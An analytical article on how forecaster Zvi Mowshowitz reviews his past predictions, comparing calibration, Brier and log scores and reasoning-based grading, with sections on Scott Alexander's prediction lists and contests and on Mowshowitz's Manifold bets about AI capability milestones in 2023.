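# How Zvi Mowshowitz grades his own past predictions about AI

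## Two ways to grade a forecast: Alexander's calibration and Mowshowitz's review of reasoning

Zvi Mowshowitz is a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, who for a time made his living placing bets and pricing prediction markets. (Prices in a prediction market work as probabilities, so if a contract that pays $1 when an event happens trades at 30 cents, the event has an implied probability of about 30%.) He now writes the newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, which has covered artificial intelligence every week since 2023. He also publicly reviews his old forecasts, says which were wrong, and assesses whether his reasoning was good, regardless of the outcome.

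The more common way to grade a forecaster is to count how many of their predictions came true at each level of confidence. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who blogged at Slate Star Codex and since 2021 has written its successor, Astral Codex Ten (ACX), started doing this for his own predictions in 2014. Mowshowitz thinks the count is worth doing but leaves out most of what matters. He worked out much of his own approach while commenting on Alexander's lists of predictions.

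### Alexander's yearly list

Early each year Alexander published a hundred or so statements about the months ahead, each with a probability. Some were about the world (Boris Johnson still prime minister, 90%) and some were about himself (at least ten tweets, 80%). He mostly avoided doing research or checking market prices. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* that he wanted to learn how well he could judge how much he knew, and he claimed no expertise on the topics.

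What he checked was calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. Of the events he called 70% likely, about 70% should occur. To make the sorting easier he turned every forecast below 50% around, so that a 10% chance of something became a 90% chance of its opposite, and then counted hits at each level. These are the results he gave in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*:

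| Stated probability | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 7 | 22% |
| 60% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 70% | 15 | 6 | 71% |
| 80% | 14 | 8 | 64% |
| 90% | 16 | 3 | 84% |

Apart from the 70% row, he had been too confident everywhere, for the first time since he began. He traced most of the misses to two errors: he expected the Covid lockdowns to end much sooner than they did, and he failed to foresee a conflict with the New York Times that disrupted his blog. He then half-defended himself. If most years are normal and a few are very strange, and nobody knows in advance which is which, then a well-calibrated person should look slightly underconfident in the normal years and badly overconfident in the strange ones. He had been 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020. The argument is sound, but it takes a lot of years to check. (The next year, in Astral Codex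 Ten's *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, he came out very slightly underconfident.)

The numbers in such a table are also less reliable than they look. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would get between 17 and 18 of those 22 forecasts at 80% right on average, and would land within two of that in about two years out of three, so 14 is low. But this calculation assumes the 22 events were independent, and they weren't, because one long lockdown could make several of the forecasts wrong at once.

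The 50% row is meaningless, because rewriting each of its nine statements as its negation would change the score from two right to seven right. Alexander knew this. In the post where he graded his 2019 list, also carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2020), he asked readers to stop complaining about it because there were things he was "genuinely 50-50 unsure of."

### What a score adds

Another problem with 50% forecasts is that they can be perfectly calibrated without telling anyone anything, as when someone says "50% heads" before every toss of a fair coin. Sam Marks, then a mathematics graduate student, made the same point with basketball. Marks wrote that someone who picks a team at random in every game of the season and gives it a 50% chance of winning will end up with near-perfect calibration, better even than that of FiveThirtyEight's statistical model. The model is still far more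 useful, because it gives higher probabilities to the teams that are more likely to win. Marks called this quality "informativeness".

Scoring rules measure both qualities together. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so it is zero for a perfect forecast and more negative for worse ones.

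Take ten matches between different teams, and name one team from each. Five of the named teams are strong, and four of those win. Five are weak, and one of those wins. Three people forecast all ten:

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every team | Yes | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 80% for the strong, 20% for the weak | Yes | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 99% for the strong, 1% for the weak | No | 0.20 | −0.93 |

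The first two people are both perfectly calibrated, but their Brier and log scores differ. The third person knows which teams are strong but is far too sure of it, and does better than the coin-flipper on the Brier score but worse on the log score. A forecaster loses 4.6 points of log score for being wrong at 99%, compared with 0.69 for being wrong at 50%.

A score is only informative when compared with another score on the same questions, though, and for years Alexander was the only person answering his. Mowshowitz helped change that when he began writing what he calls buy/sell/hold posts, in which he goes down Alexander's list and says whether he would bet above, below or at each probability, and why. Alexander borrowed the format in Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022* to comment on forecasts by Vox and the blogger Matt Yglesias. In the same post, he announced that Marks and another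 graduate student, Eric Neyman, had turned the yearly list into a contest for readers, without the personal questions.

In that first contest 508 people answered 71 questions. Marks and Neyman graded them by log score, and Astral Codex Ten reported that answering 50% to everything would have beaten only 11% of the entrants. Mowshowitz placed 54th, well ahead of Alexander, who was at the 54th percentile. Alexander made the contest official the next year. Astral Codex Ten's *2023 Prediction Contest* set fifty common questions, with a Blind Mode (no markets, no looking at other entries, five minutes of research per question) and a Full Mode without those limits. About 3,300 people entered blind, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?*. Alexander then handed the contest to Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines many people's probabilities without trading. Metaculus' *ACX 2024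 Prediction Contest* (2024) ranked entrants on a single snapshot of their forecasts in January. The 2025 contest drew 2,975 participants, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* reported that a bot finished ninth. By 2026 readers were supplying all the questions, and the prize pool was $10,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*.

The contest fixed the comparison problem but created another, because trying to win is different from giving honest probabilities. Ryan Kupyn, who won the first round, told Astral Codex Ten that he had shaped his answers to maximize his chance of coming first. He thought people were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, so he leaned toward one in his answers to several linked questions, and reckoned that without an invasion he would have done much worse than average. Someone deciding how far to trust his next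 forecast would need that explanation as well as his score, and a list of probabilities doesn't include it.

### Easy mode

Mowshowitz had set out his own view two years before that, in an April 2020 essay called "Evaluating Predictions in Hindsight." He had been bothered by Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), which argued that the press should not be blamed for failing to predict the pandemic, because prediction is very hard and even the best forecasters get things wrong. Alexander gave two examples. The polling analyst Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 29% chance just before Trump won in 2016, and the "superforecasters," people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock picked out for their accuracy, gave Brexit a 23% chance. Alexander thought they had all done about as well as anyone could, but he still used their forecasts as examples of prediction going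 wrong. Mowshowitz thought the forecasts were successes.

In the essay, Mowshowitz calls grading forecasts easy mode when there are many separate forecasts and a baseline, such as market prices, to compare them with. Hard mode is when there is only one event and no baseline.

Even easy mode has no single best test. The bluntest is whether you made money. Mowshowitz, a former trader, likes this test but lists ways it can mislead. A strategy with a small chance of ruin looks brilliant until it fails. A few large bets can swamp everything else, and bets that look unrelated often win or lose together. Some traders make nearly all their profit from other people's typing errors, so their profit is little evidence of how well they predict the future.

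If nobody bet on the forecasts, one can simulate the betting by fixing a rule for turning forecasts into wagers and running it against market prices. It is easy to cheat, even by accident, so Mowshowitz wants a different person to run the simulation, and in real time. He also warns that a mistyped historical price looks like a huge opportunity, and the simulation will record a huge profit on a trade that nobody would have honored. He keeps the bets small. A friend of his tests sports models with the Kelly formula, which sizes each bet by the bettor's supposed edge, but Mowshowitz finds that too harsh on a model that ignores the market.

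Simulated profit has a deeper flaw. It rewards a forecaster for disagreeing with the market in the right direction, by any amount. Suppose the market says 50%, the true chance is 60%, and a forecaster says 90%. Buying at 50% makes money on average, even though the forecaster's estimate was three times as far from the true chance as the market's.

His remedy is the Green Knight test, named after the knight in Arthurian legend who lets you swing at him and then takes a swing at you. You trade against the market at its price, and then the market trades the same amount against you at yours. If the market price is 50% and your estimate is 60%, you buy at an average of 55%. If your estimate is 90%, your average is 70%, and you lose money on average if the true chance is 60%. Buying at the midpoint makes money on average only when the true chance is above the midpoint, and therefore closer to your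 estimate than to the market's. Your expected Brier score is better than the market's under exactly the same condition. Mowshowitz expects nearly everyone, himself included, to fail the test unless they rely heavily on market prices when forming their own view. He says he has convincingly passed it once, outside of pure exercises in pricing derivatives.

Mowshowitz took up the log score after the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested it. Forecasters always get the best expected score by giving their honest probabilities, but in Mowshowitz's view the score has no meaning outside the exact set of questions that produced it. He wrote that one extra surprise in the set can wipe out the gains from a better model over thousands of events. He was right, at least for models that are already decent. A reader objected that a surprise at 1% lowers the score by only 4.6 points, which isn't much over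 thousands of events, but the gains are tiny too. Improving an estimate from 60% to a correct 62% adds about 0.0008 points per event on average, or less than one point per thousand events.

Calibration comes last of the numerical tests. Mowshowitz considers it a minimum standard that any forecaster must meet, and a good way to find out whether someone is trying to give real probabilities. His example of someone who isn't is the cartoonist Scott Adams, who would call things 100% certain as a persuasion technique. But calibration is easy to game. You can write your own questions about things whose odds everybody knows. Or you can fill the 75% bin half with certainties and half with coin flips, perhaps without noticing, and come out perfectly calibrated while giving the wrong probability for every item in it. He later made this complaint most directly in *Evaluating 2021 ACX Predictions*, where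 he calls calibration "a small part of making good predictions." If you make up your own questions, he argues, no number can show how well you're doing, because you might have picked easy ones, so "one must look at reasoning."

### Hard mode

Hard mode means looking at the reasoning behind a forecast. Mowshowitz suggests several questions to ask about a single past forecast, and says that this is not an exact science.

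One question Mowshowitz asks is how often an event would end the same way if it were run again. In sports, he asks what the odds would be if the same two teams played next week. For the 2016 election, he points out that Trump lost the popular vote and that a hundred thousand votes distributed differently would have changed the result. He concludes that Trump deserved a decent share of the probability but could not have been the favorite. He puts the reasonable range in hindsight at 20% to 40%, which makes Silver's number (he rounds it to about 25%) "a pretty great prediction." By the same reasoning, people who were certain Trump would win were further off than people who were certain Clinton would, even though Trump won. Mowshowitz says the same about Brexit. One reader disagreed with some force, arguing that the Brexit polls were practically tied, so there was never a good case for going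 below 40%, whereas the 2016 state polls had Trump behind.

The rerun question assumes that there is a true probability to recover. A reader discussing *What Is a Good Prediction*, a reply to Mowshowitz's essay, noticed that a forecaster can discover something real and end up further from that probability as a result. If two hidden facts pull in opposite directions and cancel out, someone who has found neither gets the right answer, while someone who has found only one gets it wrong. Distance from the true probability is then a poor measure of who reasoned better.

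Mowshowitz also asks what he knows now that he didn't know then, and whether he could have found it out. He looks for unstated assumptions. Alexander had been 90% sure that Trump's approval rating would be below 50% at the end of 2019, and Mowshowitz thought this assumed that nothing big would happen that year. He also checks whether a person's probabilities fit together, which he can do without knowing how events turned out. Alexander gave Trump a 90% chance of still being president at the end of 2019 but only a 70% chance of leading the markets for the Republican nomination. That leaves at least a 20% chance that Trump would be in office but not leading, at a time when he had no credible challenger. Alexander's forecasts therefore made this at least twice as likely as Trump leaving office for any reason.

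The essay's best example is Alexander's forecast of who would lead the Democratic field at the end of 2019, which gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each. Mowshowitz thought this was sloppy because Biden was a former vice president who led most of the polls and Sanders had been runner-up last time, while O'Rourke was a congressman who had lost one close race. The forecast also left only 20% for Elizabeth Warren and some fifteen others. Mowshowitz would have given them 30% to 40%.

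A calibration check can treat these as four forecasts, each made at 80%, that a given person will *not* lead. If one of the four comes out ahead, no matter which, three of the forecasts are right, and 75% is close enough to 80% to look fine. The same would be true of almost any four plausible names. So Alexander gets a good calibration score for an estimate that, if Mowshowitz is right, no one who had thought about the candidates for ten minutes should have made.

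### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied in the comments and conceded a fair amount. His main defense was that beating the market matters to investors and gamblers, but most people can just use the market price when there is one. He wanted forecasts for questions with no market price, such as whether a new virus would become a pandemic or whether he'd be happier if he quit his job. Calibration is one of the few checks that still work for those questions. He had also estimated Biden's chances of winning by feel, without a model that anyone could test on past elections.

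Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts are worth most where there are no markets. Where markets exist, he suggested making the forecast before looking at them, as he often did himself. He later built this into his posts. *2024 ACX Predictions* lists a blind number made without market influence, a number he would buy or sell to, and the number he entered on Metaculus after adjusting for the market. He also thought that forecasts made on instinct could be reviewed, since there is probably some model behind the instinct, and checking whether the numbers are consistent is a way to find out what it is.

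Alexander and Mowshowitz disagreed about whether to call a forecast wrong if it gave an event a 25% chance, that was the best estimate the evidence allowed, and the event happened. Alexander was inclined to call it intelligently made but wrong, though he regarded the question as semantic and wasn't much attached to his answer. Mowshowitz thought the semantics mattered because most people hear "wrong" as a judgment of the forecaster, and "right" as praise for someone like Adams, who put Trump at 98% in May 2016. Telling people that a well-reasoned estimate was wrong teaches them to sound certain. A long-run score can't correct this, because hardly anyone has one.

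Some of this confusion comes from the yearly lists themselves. A commenter at Slate Star Codex pointed out that Alexander, in Silver's place, would have written "Clinton wins (71% confidence)" and later struck it out as a miss. Another replied that "I got that one wrong" means something different in a calibration count than it does about a single forecast that people might act on. That seems correct, and it favors Mowshowitz. In a count, "wrong" only records that the prediction didn't come true, and a quarter of the predictions a forecaster makes at 75% should fail.

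In his other, more serious objection, Alexander doubted that anyone who knew the result of an old forecast could keep that knowledge from affecting the grade. Psychologists call this problem hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable something was once you know it happened. Alexander agreed with most of Mowshowitz's criticisms, but pointed out that this proved little, because two people who know the outcome will naturally agree with each other more than either would with his own earlier self.

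One example is the 20% Alexander gave Biden on the list he wrote in December 2018, when it wasn't clear that Biden would run at all. A few months later, markets still put his chance of running only in the low 70s. Alexander's 20% was above the market price, and he later made good money betting on Biden. Mowshowitz accepted that this was an excellent trade but held that 20% was still far too low. He supported this with a new test, which was to work backward from the price after Biden entered the race. Biden had been trading around 15%, and his price more than doubled when he entered. But this test supports Alexander's number better than Mowshowitz allowed. If Biden had a 70% chance of running and was worth a little over 30% once he did, the fair price beforehand was a little over 21%, close to Alexander's 20%.

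Alexander had also given Theresa May a 70% chance of remaining prime minister through 2019, but she resigned. Mowshowitz thought 70% was too high for someone facing an impossible problem. Alexander replied that May had recently survived a confidence vote, which protected her from another one until December, and that she had already failed many times without quitting. He granted that Mowshowitz was right about the outcome, but doubted that anyone could, or should, have talked him out of the number a year earlier.

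Mowshowitz didn't claim to have an answer to this. He thought there had mostly been enough information to see that Trump would be renominated, but added that he couldn't be sure he was "playing fair here, either." For future forecasts, he proposed writing down the basic reasoning at the time, so that the later review can use a record of it that the outcome can't alter. He added that if you get the right answer for the wrong reasons, you can still mark yourself wrong and learn from it. His buy/sell/hold posts already have most of what this requires, since he gives reasons for many of the numbers and writes a verdict on each prediction after the year ends.

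## What he found when he graded his forecasts for 2020, 2021 and 2023

Alexander was the first person to score Mowshowitz against anyone else on these lists. In April 2020 Alexander's yearly predictions included twenty questions about the Covid pandemic, such as whether the US would have fewer than 300,000 deaths by the end of the year. Mowshowitz looked at Alexander's probabilities while answering, as he usually did. Bucky, a user of the forum Less Wrong, also answered the questions, but deleted Alexander's numbers first to avoid anchoring on them.

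Alexander graded all three the following February, in a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2021) also carried. He used a log score with a constant added, so that answering 50% earns nothing. A correct answer given with near certainty earns 0.69 points, and a wrong one can cost any amount. A reader who redid the sums in the comments at Astral Codex Ten got 0.81 for Mowshowitz, −0.54 for Alexander and −1.95 for Bucky. Alexander and Bucky would have done better by saying 50% to everything. (These sums are easy to get wrong. Another reader, who had kept private forecasts, reported a winning 3.34 in *Grading myself on SSC's 2020 predictions*, until commenters found a slip in the formula and one of them made it about −1.9.)

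Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten that twenty questions could produce this ranking by coincidence, but he didn't believe it had. "I will never bet against Zvi on anything," he wrote. The scores don't justify that much confidence. Mowshowitz had given a 95% chance that New York would still be "widely considered" the worst-hit US city. Alexander wanted to rule that it wasn't, then changed his mind after Mowshowitz polled people on Twitter. Under the first ruling, Mowshowitz would have scored about −2.1 and Alexander about −2.7. The order would have been the same, but the decision about the vague phrase "widely considered" changed Mowshowitz's total by 2.9 points, more than twice the gap between him and Alexander.

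Mowshowitz also had the advantage of seeing Alexander's answers from the start. After Bucky compared his own list with Alexander's, he wanted to move four of his Covid answers toward Alexander's. Adopting Alexander's answers on those four would have raised Bucky's score by about 1.1 points.

Mowshowitz had the best score on the twenty questions, but his own review of his forecasts was harsher. All three forecasters had given a 10% chance that the San Francisco Bay Area's lockdown would last until Election Day, and Alexander ruled that it had. A reader objected that Mowshowitz had explicitly read the question as asking about one continuous lockdown, and that the rules had loosened in between. Mowshowitz agreed that the result was ambiguous, but thought 10% was a really bad prediction either way and that he should have said at least 25%. He had vastly underestimated what he calls the control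 system, meaning the way people and governments tighten precautions when infections rise and relax them when infections fall.

### 2021: bad answers with a common cause

The routine for 2021 was the same, with more questions. Mowshowitz went through Alexander's list in April, and early the next year he put the outcome and a new verdict underneath his old words. Four of the questions show how this works:

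| Event by the end of 2021 | Alexander | Mowshowitz | Happened? | Mowshowitz's later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's approval rating above 50% | 80% | 80% (hold) | No | About 50% |
| Google widely allows remote work, no questions asked | 20% | 30%, then 10% | Yes, but disputed | 30% was good, 10% was bad |
| Fewer than 10,000 US Covid cases a day in December | 30% | 70% | No | 40% to 50% |
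| A new variant causes over a quarter of cases | 50% | 60% | Yes | Didn't fit his other answers |

He had written that it would take a surprising event to push Biden's approval rating down that far. Looking back, he said he had assumed that Democrats outnumber Republicans and would approve of Biden pretty much regardless, and "that's simply wrong." Democrats noticed that things weren't going well. He also hadn't checked the market, which was at 61%.

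Mowshowitz assumed that Google was still allowing remote work and thought Alexander's 20% chance that it would continue to do so was too low, so he raised it to 30%. A reader pointed out that Google had said in March that it would not, and called betting against continued remote work easy money. Mowshowitz cut his forecast to 10%. About a week later, Google relaxed its policy. In the review, he called the 10% his worst prediction on the list so far, because he had believed a company's announcement so firmly in the middle of a pandemic.

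A Google manager then commented that remote work was open to everyone only during the pandemic, and that afterwards people had to apply. Mowshowitz at first kept the grade but thought his mistake looked much less bad. Later he decided that the question hadn't clearly resolved either way. So reviewing the reasoning doesn't eliminate arguments about how a question resolved, since how bad the reasoning looks can depend on what happened.

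Of these four questions, he disagreed with Alexander most about December cases. Vaccination was going quickly, and he thought that if the US got the virus under control everywhere, cases would fall below 10,000 a day well before then. He bought from Alexander's 30% up to 70% and said he wouldn't let anyone take the bet away from him. Then the Delta variant arrived, followed by Omicron. Mowshowitz still thought the pandemic would probably have wound down without them, so the question was how likely those variants had been.

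On the same list, he gave a 70% chance that cases would fall below 10,000 and a 60% chance that some variant nobody yet knew about would make up more than a quarter of cases. Even if cases were certain to fall below 10,000 without such a variant, that would account for only 40 of the 70 percentage points. The other 30 had to come from scenarios with a new variant, so cases had to fall that low in at least half of those scenarios. This was logically possible, since a new variant might have been no harder to control than the old ones, but he never argued for it. When he noticed the 60% in his review, he wrote that he was confused about what his other predictions were doing there.

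He made the same mistake when he gave a 75% chance that most people in Alexander's grocery store wouldn't be wearing masks, and an 80% chance, "before I even start thinking", that India would pass the US in official cases. Neither happened. He made these forecasts in April 2021, when the pandemic looked closer to ending than ever before.

Mowshowitz judged his forecasts about the rest of the world good but not great, and thought there was little to learn from the ones about Alexander's personal life. The Covid forecasts were a disaster. They all failed together because they relied on one model, but he didn't accept this as an excuse, since most of them were stupid and didn't just look that way. He gave himself "an overall lousy grade."

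A review of the reasoning can show that the 60% forecast about variants should have changed the 70% forecast about cases. A calibration table would only show the first as a success and the second as a failure.

It doesn't settle Alexander's worry about hindsight, though. When Mowshowitz named a better number for a question about the world, it was nearly always closer to what happened. One exception was the attempt to recall California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which failed. Mowshowitz still thought Alexander's 5% had been too low. Some of this is fair, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. But a reviewer biased by knowing the results would produce much the same numbers.

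Mowshowitz also approved at least one forecast too easily. He had put the chance of a major flare-up between Russia and Ukraine at 15%, and none came in 2021. When he graded this in early 2022, Russian troops were already massed on the border. He was reasonably happy with the number, called the crisis standard posturing, and said he still didn't expect actual fighting. Russia invaded that February. In *2024 ACX Predictions* he called doubting the invasion until days before it began one of his worst recent mistakes. The 15% may have been fine for 2021, but grading it after a quiet year hadn't exposed the problem with his reasoning.

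### A kinder number, and what it left out

When Alexander graded his own 2021 list, he also reported a comparison in which Mowshowitz did well. Simon M, another Less Wrong user, published it as *Scott Alexander 2021 predictions market prices resolution* (2022). Simon M found market forecasts for 19 of the questions and calculated Brier scores of 0.20 for Alexander, 0.16 for Mowshowitz and 0.14 for the market. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he thought this was slightly unfair to him, because Mowshowitz had seen his guesses and could choose which ones to adjust.

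Some of the inputs to the scores are odd. Simon M's spreadsheet lists Alexander's forecast for a flare-up between Russia and Ukraine as 32%, but Alexander gave 20% in his post. Correcting this barely changes his average, which still rounds to 0.20. The two questions about the Dow Jones stock index matter more. Alexander was 90% sure that the index would end the year above 35,000 and 70% sure that it would pass 37,500. Mowshowitz called this complete insanity and said to bet against the 90% while buying index funds, but he gave no probability for either question. Simon M filled in the market's numbers for him, and these two questions account for more than a quarter of Mowshowitz's lead over Alexander.

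The market's lead over Mowshowitz is even less certain, because it depends on how one question is scored. The question was whether more than 66% of Americans would be vaccinated. By the end of the year, more than 66% had received a first shot, but only about 62% were fully vaccinated. Simon M counted this as a yes. If it is counted as a no, Mowshowitz and the market both score 0.17.

Mowshowitz had complaints of his own. He often hadn't looked at market prices, and "buy to 70%" means that he thought the chance was at least 70%, so the number where he stopped wasn't his real estimate. He also found that Simon M had worked from an outdated copy of his post and had one of his answers wrong, which Simon M then fixed. (The log scores have a worse problem. As a reader pointed out, the formula is wrong, and for events that happened the penalty grows the more confident the forecaster was.)

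But Mowshowitz acknowledged in his review that the comparison left out his worst Covid forecasts. The 19 questions include vaccination rates, vitamin D and the AstraZeneca vaccine. They don't include December cases, India, masks, remote work at Google or any of the questions about new variants and new treatments.

Adding the eight missing pandemic questions, at the numbers the two men posted, reverses the result. Alexander scores about 0.23 and Mowshowitz about 0.25, the same as answering 50% to everything. Alexander stays ahead even without the disputed Google question. The numbers where Mowshowitz stopped trading also understate his error here, because on most of these questions he had moved in the wrong direction and his real estimates were presumably further out. The "lousy" grade was therefore more accurate than the favorable score.

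### 2023: thirty wins and twelve losses

He had a much better record to review for 2023. That February he went through the questions in Alexander's contest and traded on many of them at Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money called mana (M). This gave him prices set by other people and a numerical result, which most of his earlier forecasts lacked.

He made or lost at least M1 in 42 markets. He came out ahead in 30 and behind in 12, and his average win and average loss were both M185, for a net profit of around M3,300. He won 71% of the time, while the odds at his first trades implied that he would win about 58%.

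If those odds were right, he should have expected about 24 wins. If we assume the markets were independent, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so 30 wins is a little less than two standard deviations above the expected number. Someone with no edge would do that well about one time in twenty. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that he knew something the prices didn't reflect.

His win rate is weaker evidence of skill because the markets weren't independent. He bet in one market that Donald Trump would be leading the race for the Republican nomination at the end of the year, and in another that Ron DeSantis wouldn't be. These were nearly the same bet, and he won M465 on one and M553 on the other. Several more markets depended on how the war in Ukraine went, and others on what Elon Musk did with Twitter. If the 42 markets amounted to about 25 separate bets, luck would produce the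 same win rate roughly one time in ten.

The 71% and the 58% also measure slightly different things. The 58% comes from his opening trades, but whether he won or lost depends on everything he did in a market during the year. He could add to a bet when the price was slow to adjust to news, or get out when he realized he had been wrong. He admitted in a footnote to *2024 ACX Predictions* that this gave him "an unfair advantage." His first bet on Twitter's revenue was wrong, for example, but a cheap hedge later cut the loss from about M200 to M10. Later trades could also hurt him. He sold out of a bet on augmented reality headsets at a nice profit, went back in without noticing a product that counted, and lost M182.

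His profit also depends a lot on a few markets. His biggest win, M941, came from a question about whether China would confirm more than 25 million Covid cases. Everyone knew far more people had been infected, but Mowshowitz noticed that China had stopped reporting and that the official count used for the question stood at zero, so he bet that nothing would change. That win and the two bets on the Republican race made up about 35% of everything he won. The China bet was a good trade, but it shows more skill at reading how a question will be resolved than at predicting epidemics.

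As in 2021, he graded his reasoning separately from whether each bet made or lost money. He made M24 on Finland and Sweden joining NATO but called his logic bad because he hadn't considered whether Finland would join alone. He made M179 on Vladimir Putin staying in power but didn't think it was an especially good bet. He lost M430 betting on higher inflation but maintained that the market had been far too sure of a fortunate outcome. After losing M195 on whether Trump would be indicted, he reluctantly concluded that four indictments meant he had probably been wrong.

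He also found that his edge had come from events with market odds of 25% or less that he considered even less likely. Almost none of these events happened, and the pattern held in other markets he traded during the year. He thinks people like to bet on dramatic things happening, so betting against them should win over time.

He's probably right that such prices tend to be too high. But this kind of strategy looks best in a dull year, and he had warned in his 2020 essay about methods that win steadily until something goes badly wrong. One crazy event can set off others, and then many of these bets lose at once. He thought 2023 had lacked such events, at least outside AI, and concluded, "I assume I ran lucky."

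2022 is the obvious year to check this against, since it began with a major war he hadn't expected. A search found no review by Mowshowitz of his forecasts for that year. He placed 54th in that year's reader contest, which gives no sign that his forecasting collapsed. But the ranking doesn't show which of his arguments failed, and that would be the most useful thing to know about a year in which he made one of his worst mistakes.

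### Forecasting blind

Mowshowitz took a different lesson from 2023, which was that he had been too timid. He had repeatedly deferred to market prices that turned out to be silly, and so made small bets where he should have made large ones. His record also couldn't show how well he forecast without those prices because, as he pointed out, once you anchor to the market, your calibration is mostly the market's.

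So for 2024 he added the blind forecast. He could look up facts and check financial markets, but he couldn't look at prediction markets until he had written down a probability. Sometimes he landed almost exactly on the price. He gave Mike Johnson an 80% chance of remaining Speaker of the House all year, and Manifold said 81%. In other cases he was nowhere near it:

| Event in 2024 | Blind | Manifold | Entered on Metaculus |
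|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's crewed Artemis II mission flies to the Moon | 85% | 17% | 22% |
| US removes cannabis from its strictest drug category | 80% | 34% | 55% |
| Benjamin Netanyahu remains Israel's prime minister all year | 25% | 53% | 40% |

He first heard of Artemis II a few minutes before forecasting it. He looked at how rarely NASA's earlier crewed missions had failed or slipped by more than a few weeks. Then he saw the market price, realized that those delays had come much later in the process, and moved his forecast almost all the way to the price. On cannabis he knew more about how the decision would be made, so he moved only about halfway, which he thought was both arrogant and cowardly.

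The only score found for Mowshowitz's blind forecasts is a halfway estimate in Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest Halfway Review* (2024). Only five of the 36 questions had resolved by then, so the blogger assumed that the crowd's current probabilities on Metaculus were correct and calculated the expected Brier score for each set of forecasts. The result was 0.183 for Mowshowitz's blind forecasts, 0.176 for the blogger's own and 0.167 for the crowd's forecasts from the start of the contest. This method counts every disagreement with the crowd as a mistake, even when the forecaster is right and the crowd is wrong.

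The year's events are a better test, and the outcomes went against him on the three questions in the table. Artemis II didn't fly in 2024, cannabis stayed in the strictest drug category, and Netanyahu stayed in office. These were his three largest disagreements with Manifold, and each time the forecast he entered on Metaculus after seeing the market was more accurate than his blind one. He did better on whether Trump would be convicted of a felony before the election, which happened in May. The chance was 35% on Manifold, and Mowshowitz put it at 60%, though he had accidentally seen a related forecast first.

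## How he has graded his predictions about AI

Five of the fifty questions in Alexander's contest for 2023 were about AI models, and Mowshowitz bet on all of them. The four that had paid out by the time he wrote his review earned him M31 in total, out of a profit of around M3,300 for the year. Four questions are far too few to judge him by, though M31 is a small profit for someone who writes about AI every week.

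| Event in 2023 | His bet | Happened? | Result | His verdict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Yes, up to 91% | Yes | +M58 | Should have been above 95% |
| AI wins a programming competition | Yes, up to 42% | No | −M74 | "Clearly wrong" |
| A damaging deepfake makes a major front page | No, down to 39% | Yes | −M153 | Not convinced that it happened |
| Someone releases "DALL-E, but for videos" | Yes, up to 85% | Yes | +M200 | Something was always going to count |
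| An image model wins Alexander's bet | No, from 71% | No | Open when he wrote | The price had started too high |

These short titles leave out the detailed conditions, some of which appear in *Register your predictions for 2023* (2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. For the programming prediction to come true, a major news source had to report that an AI had entered a competition against at least two other good participants and won the top prize. Mowshowitz's gut feeling was that this had at least a 50% chance of happening, because progress was fast and AI companies had the money and motive to show off their systems. By the end of the year he thought AI was remarkably good at coding, but he could find no sign of such a win. He took the blame but didn't say which part of his argument had failed, so he graded the outcome more than the reasoning.

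The deepfake question had a low bar. The fake had to harm someone who believed it, but making one nameable person genuinely upset was enough. Mowshowitz noticed this but still put the chance at about 35%. He thought voice copying was already "scary good," but he had heard of hardly any real cases. Something seemed to be holding them back, and he saw no reason for that to change in 2023. The question resolved yes. Even then, he asked "Who was harmed?" and couldn't work out which news story had counted or what the damage was, which makes the miss hard to learn from.

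### Know your judge

On video, he bet M1,000 based on the question's wording, which required clips to be at least ten seconds long but didn't require them to be good. He thought the only real risk was that Alexander would decide they weren't good enough. He won the bet, although at the end of the year he found the available video generators "highly disappointing and rather useless."

The image question depended even more on a judge. In June 2022 Alexander had bet a commenter $100 that within three years an image model would be able to follow complicated instructions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the bet used five prompts, one of which asked for a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library with a key-carrying raven on her shoulder. The model got ten tries at each prompt and had to get every detail right at least once on three of the five. Alexander declared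 victory after three months. Edwin Chen, who ran a company that evaluates AI output, had his staff check, and they credited Alexander with only one of the five prompts. The contest question was whether a model would win the bet in 2023 "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction."

Mowshowitz agreed with Chen that Alexander hadn't won yet, but he noted that Chen's standard was strict and bet M270 against a win. A year later, with the result still open, he tried the prompts on OpenAI's DALL-E 3, making two images for each. One prompt clearly succeeded, one could be judged either way, one might have worked with more tries, and two looked hopeless. He concluded that the price had started out too high. Chen's team then gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Alexander won the bet in June 2025, when a newer model got all five. This is the only one of the five questions that Mowshowitz graded before he knew the answer,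 so hindsight can't explain his verdict.

Alexander decided how every question in this contest resolved, according to Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022). Some entrants foresaw the difficulty. One reader at Astral Codex Ten listed seven questions where most of the uncertainty was about how Alexander would judge them, including every question in the table except the one about GPT-4. Another thought the video question, and arguably the deepfake one, had already come true in 2022.

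The final prices suggest that these readers were right. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, which lists the Manifold markets, shows the image question ending at 62% and the deepfake question at 90%. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) resolved no, even though the crowd was at 90% for a win. By then the year was over and anyone could try the models, so the remaining doubt was mostly about how the judge would rule.

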